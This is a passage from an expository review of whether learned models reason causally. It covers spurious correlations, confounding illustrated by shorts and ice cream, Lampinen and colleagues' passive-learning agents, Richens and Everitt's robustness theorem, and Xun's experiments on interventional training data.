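α is the strength of the spurious part, λ is the penalty, and ρ_S and ρ_C are the covariances of the spurious and causal parts with the outcome. The constant κ depends only on how the hospitals in the test differ. With a penalty of 0.001, raising α from 0.1 to 1 increases the first factor from 0.91 to almost 1, and raising α further has almost no effect. The ratio then depends on how well each part predicts the outcome. In simulations, the measured ratio had a correlation of 0.997 with ρ_S / ρ_C for ridge regression and 0.979 for TabPFN.

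Giving the learners more examples from the same hospital didn't help. Where the spurious signal was strong, the extra examples multiplied the ratio by up to 1.74, because the correlation is real within that hospital and more examples make it easier to estimate. Adding examples with the spurious part swapped, so that it no longer tracked the outcome, cut the ratio by 74% for ridge regression and 98.8% for TabPFN. These results apply when the causal and spurious parts are separate inputs. If a single input is the sum of the two, the model's weight cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio can't show what the model relies on.

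### Why more of the same data may not help

The hospital is an instance of a more general argument, which is that training on fixed data leaves a model confused about causes however large the model or the dataset. Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream mainly when the sun is out, and the records list clothing and purchases but not the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't. If s is the share of shorts-wearing that happens in the sun, then

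P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 · s + 0.25 · (1 − s)

This comes to 77% in a sunny town where s is 0.8 and 38% in a cloudy town where s is 0.2. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from both towns, with no record of which town each person lives in, does best by predicting 57.5%, which is almost 20 points off in each town. More records from these two towns only make the 57.5% estimate more precise. Records from other towns change the average, but no single prediction is right for every town.

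The consequences are worse if someone uses the model to make decisions. If the weather explains the whole association between wearing shorts and buying ice cream, a seller who hands out free shorts will sell no more ice cream than before. The decision breaks the correlation, because people now wear shorts for a reason other than the sun. Developers commonly train models to predict recorded data and then use them to choose actions, so this kind of shift should be common.

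The argument has two premises that may not hold for a large language model. One is that the model can't infer the hidden cause. Real records mention sunscreen, dates and place names as well as shorts, and the model could combine these into an internal estimate of how sunny it was. If the estimate were perfect, the model would predict 90% or 25% as appropriate, regardless of the town. However, even if the model infers a common factor behind shorts, sunscreen and ice cream, the records may not be enough to determine whether that factor is sunshine or, say, the school holidays. Gregor Mendel inferred factors of inheritance that nobody could see at the time, but he did it by choosing which pea plants to cross, which was an intervention.

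The other premise, that fixed data contain nothing about interventions except correlations, doesn't hold for text, because people write about causes. A language model's training text includes statements that the moon causes the tides and that correlation isn't causation, as well as the results of thousands of controlled experiments. Most people also learn most of their science from reading. Small children do experiment constantly by dropping and pushing things, which a language model doesn't do while training on text, but this mostly teaches them simple physics. People are much worse at working out how three or more variables affect each other when the relations are probabilistic, and usually have to be taught how.

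I think a stronger objection is that a model might write correctly about causes without using that knowledge when it answers a question. When Yu and Zhou replaced the names in causal questions with placeholders, the five small models lost 10.7 points on questions about whether one thing raises the chance of another, but on average lost nothing on questions about observed probabilities. We would expect this if the models were recalling familiar causal claims. But the models had to answer with a single word, so they had no room to work anything out. With five solved examples in the prompt, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% on the placeholder versions, higher than the 64.0% it scored on the original questions without examples. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, lost 3.2 points, about half the average loss of the other large models, although about a fifth of its outputs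 contained no usable answer.

Scale may also help for a more speculative reason. Sunshine explains why shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together, so a model under pressure to describe its data compactly may learn that one cause instead of many separate associations. But it may keep the associations as well, as the networks that Qiu and colleagues studied kept neurons for both the core and the spurious rule. Further training in the setting where people use the model could supply the missing interventions, but if that training only rewards prediction, it may just replace the old correlations with new ones.

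To test whether larger models are less confused, researchers could train models of several sizes, varying the share of records from sunny towns at each size. They could then ask each model both who will buy ice cream and what would happen if someone handed out shorts.

### What passive learners can pick up

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent can learn to find causes without acting during training. In each episode, a newly drawn network of causal links connected five variables, A to E. An expert set each variable in turn and observed how the others responded. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best variable to change. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions.

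In the training data, D never influenced E, either directly or through other variables. At test time, the agent chose its own actions in networks where D was the strongest influence on E, and it still earned close to the highest possible reward. Simpler rules can also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them. One repeated whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of the goal variable, another picked the variable that had changed the goal variable most, and two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of these rules. It had therefore found and used a causal link that was absent from its training data. It needed to run its own experiments to do this, since a follow-up showed that watching the variables at test time wasn't enough.

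In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to experiment on just the marked variables, even when the cue marked a combination it had never marked in the training data.

This weakens the case against fixed data, but only when the data record interventions and their results. The agent was passive, but its training data contained many such records, and it could learn from them as a person can learn from experiments described in a scientific paper. Most of the training sets described so far have no records of this kind. For example, a photograph of a gull on a lake doesn't show what happened when someone moved the gull.

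Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents on perfectly confounded data. The object that earned a reward was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. They also had to predict a written explanation that mentioned one of the three. In a test that separated the properties, agents trained on explanations about shape chose the object with the unusual shape, and the same happened with colour and texture. The explanations gave the agents information they would otherwise have needed conflicting examples to learn. But the researchers could steer the agents towards any of the three properties by choosing the explanation, so the agents were following the explanations and hadn't discovered a cause for themselves.

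They then gave a related task, in words, to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked episodes. One property was relevant in some of them, and a second was relevant in the others. Chinchilla could then handle episodes where a third property was relevant, if the prompt included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked the four episodes because they worked well on the first two properties, so a prompt that wasn't selected this way might do worse. All of these tasks had few variables and few possible actions, and none had causal loops.

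### How much robustness requires a causal model

Coping with enough different kinds of change would be strong evidence that a model reasons causally, unlike coping with just one kind. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this sort in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

In this setting, an agent sees part of its environment and makes a decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment, and its *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls below the best possible. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it or turning "on" into "off". A *mixture* applies several such interventions with chosen probabilities, and the agent knows which mixture is being used.

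The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its payoff, and that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. For almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under every possible mixture are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on the expected payoff. If the agent isn't optimal but its regret never exceeds δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may miss weak causal links. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

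The machine with the lamp, the heater and the fan can illustrate how decisions reveal causes. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether the fan is running without seeing the machine. It knows that someone has either switched the heater on, with probability p, or switched the fan off. If switching the heater on makes the fan run with probability q, the fan is running with probability pq, and the agent should bet that it is running when pq is more than one half.

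In the causal machine q is 0.82, so the best bet changes when p reaches 0.61. In the confounded machine q is 0.5, and betting against the fan is best for every p below 1. Someone who knows only where the agent's bets change can calculate q and tell the two machines apart. The proof by Richens and Everitt works similarly, by searching for the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes.

The theorem implies that an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under at least one mixture. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such changes. The theorem is about the information contained in an agent's decisions. It doesn't imply that the network contains a diagram of causes, or that ordinary training will produce an agent that does well under every mixture.

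They reach a conclusion about training data that fits the argument about shorts and ice cream. Suppose a label causes a feature, as a disease causes a symptom. Without further assumptions, no number of examples of the two together can show which causes which. But we need to know the direction to build a model that can cope with changes in either one. The training data must therefore include something else, such as unlabelled examples from the changed setting.

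### Why an ordinary sweep falls short

A reliance curve doesn't come close to meeting the theorem's condition. The theorem concerns one agent under many changes, whereas each point on the curve comes from a different model, usually tested under one or two. Nearly all of those changes are to the link between the label and the planted pattern. The condition covers changes to every variable in the environment that influences the payoff, including variables the agent can't see, and every mixture of those changes.

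Changing only the background also reveals little about a classifier's causal reasoning, even if the classifier handles the change perfectly. Going by the bird is the best rule for every background, so an ideal classifier never has to change its rule. In the betting example, we learned about the machine from the point at which the best bet changed, but there is no such point here. A classifier's reliance curve could stay at zero for every agreement rate even if the classifier had no representation of why waterbirds and water usually go together.

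Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, but they leave open how much. Their theorem also assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, so it doesn't cover actions such as handing out shorts to sell ice cream. They expect the theorem to extend to such cases because they make this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

### Varying the share of interventional data

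Xun (2026) ran a sweep to test causal direction in *Evidence-Type Competition*. The sweep used artificial worlds of 5 to 12 variables in which a hidden factor pushes X up and Y down, while X itself raises Y. The hidden factor has the stronger influence, so high X goes with low Y in observations, but Y rises if someone sets X to a high value. This reversal is a form of Simpson's paradox, and a model that relies on the correlation will get the direction of the effect wrong.

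The model was a transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained from scratch on records from such worlds. Each input had a few records from one world and a question about Y after someone set X to a given value. Xun asked the question for five values of X and fitted a line through the answers. A positive slope means the model's answers have the right direction.

The sweep varied the share of training examples that came from interventions. At test time the records in the input were always observations.

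| Interventional share of training data | Share of worlds with the correct sign |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.4 |

Accuracy showed no trend, and Xun attributes the initial 0.5 to luck. The size of the slope grew steadily from 0.169 to 0.384, but its overall sign stayed negative. Xun concludes that the model learned the size of effects from interventions but copied their direction from the observations it was given.

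Xun doesn't report how many worlds or seeds the sweep used. It probably used ten worlds and one training run per level, since the scores are in tenths and the paper mentions a ten-world procedure elsewhere. If so, a score of 0.4 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 17% to 69%. The sweep therefore rules out a jump to near-perfect accuracy but not a moderate rise or fall, so Xun goes too far in calling the hypothesis falsified.

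A model also couldn't pass the test by reasoning from the records, because a handful of observations can't settle the direction of an effect when a common cause is hidden. It could do well only if it had learned in training that the planted effects were always positive. Copying the correlation was sensible, since most pairs of variables in these worlds weren't confounded and the correlation usually gave the right answer. The low scores show that interventional training didn't stop models from copying the correlation, not that models can't learn causal direction.

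### Evidence that points both ways

Xun's larger comparison used 50 worlds and varied the records in the input. All the training questions were now about interventions. Xun counted a slope between −0.05 and 0.05 as flat.

| Records in the input | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

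Some reversals will happen by chance, since each interventional record is a single noisy draw. Xun simulated a perfect reader that fits a line to four such records, and it got the sign wrong 26% of the time. Averaging the predictions over eight independently drawn sets of records, as the comparison did, cut this to 9%. Four reversals in 50 are about what a perfect reader would produce, while 19 are far more. Guessing is a fairer standard for the model that saw only observations, because its records don't contain the answer. Of its 36 worlds with a clear slope, it reversed 29, compared with 18 expected from guessing, so it was following the correlation.

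The middle row is the most informative because it shows cases where the model had interventional evidence and often contradicted it. The pattern was consistent across seeds, with 18 or 19 reversals in each of three training runs with mixed records and three or four in each of two runs with interventions only.

However, the three rows come from three models, each trained and tested on its own kind of records, so the table alone can't show whether the training records or the test records made the difference. Xun separated the two by changing only the input of the model trained on mixed records. With four interventional records and one observation, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds. With two observations it was right in 22, and with four in 17, while the reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11. In another test, replacing the numbers in the observations with zeros raised the correct answers from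 16 to 25 out of 33. The model could evidently use the interventions, but observations in the same input stopped it from doing so.

Xun traced the effect to the model's processing of the observations. Copying the activations for zeroed records into a run with the real records restored almost all of the lost slope when done at the third or fourth of the model's eight layers. This locates the effect in the activations for those records but doesn't identify a small circuit responsible for it.

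The 41 correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because every effect in the 50 worlds was positive. A model that always answered "positive" would have scored 50. Xun checked for this with worlds adapted from CLadder, where 27 of 50 effects were negative. Both models had largely learned that effects are positive. The model trained only on interventions got the direction wrong in 24 of the 27 worlds with negative effects, and the model trained on mixed records got it wrong in 25.

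Xun then retrained the models on worlds with effects of either sign. On worlds like those in training, the interventions-only model produced slopes averaging 74% of the true size with the correct sign, compared with 18% for the original model, so it had learned to infer an effect's direction from the evidence. The model trained on mixed records produced almost no slope. On the CLadder worlds, the retrained models still tended to give positive answers, for reasons that Xun couldn't identify.

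The experiments give little evidence that scale removes the problem. At 930 million parameters, the model trained on mixed records reversed the causal direction in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, while the model trained only on interventions reversed it in 3 of 50. But both larger models also got the direction right less often than the small ones, in 12 of 44 and 14 of 50 worlds. They had the same number of training steps as the small models and a different learning rate, so they may have needed more training.

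### Matching the test to the claim

Claims about causal reasoning range from modest to very strong, and the stronger ones need tests that a reliance curve doesn't include.

| Claim about the model | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| It makes little use of the planted pattern | Change only the pattern in each test input |
| It will cope when correlations change | Vary several patterns, including ones absent from the sweep |
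| It can tell an effect from a correlation | Ask about interventions in matched confounded and causal cases |
| It can work out unfamiliar causes | Hold out causal links from training, and supply interventional records or let it experiment |
| It uses interventions when observations disagree with them | Put both in the same input, with positive and negative effects equally common |
| It has a causal model of its whole environment | Change every relevant variable, separately and in mixtures |

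CausalFlip tests the third claim, since its questions are about which events cause which. It doesn't test the fourth or fifth, because it never gives the model the results of an intervention. The agents of Lampinen and colleagues are good evidence for the fourth claim in small networks. Xun's mixed records show how a model can fail the fifth even when it has the skill that claim requires.

An experimenter could add several of these tests to a sweep. In the lamp, heater and fan example, the sweep might vary the share of training machines in which the lamp controls both other parts. Every model would be tested on the same machines, including some with links that no training machine had. The input for each test machine would list how often the heater and fan agree and what happened when someone switched the heater on by hand. Half of the test machines should be causal and half confounded. Otherwise,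 a model trained mostly on confounded machines could score well by always answering that switching on the heater doesn't affect the fan.
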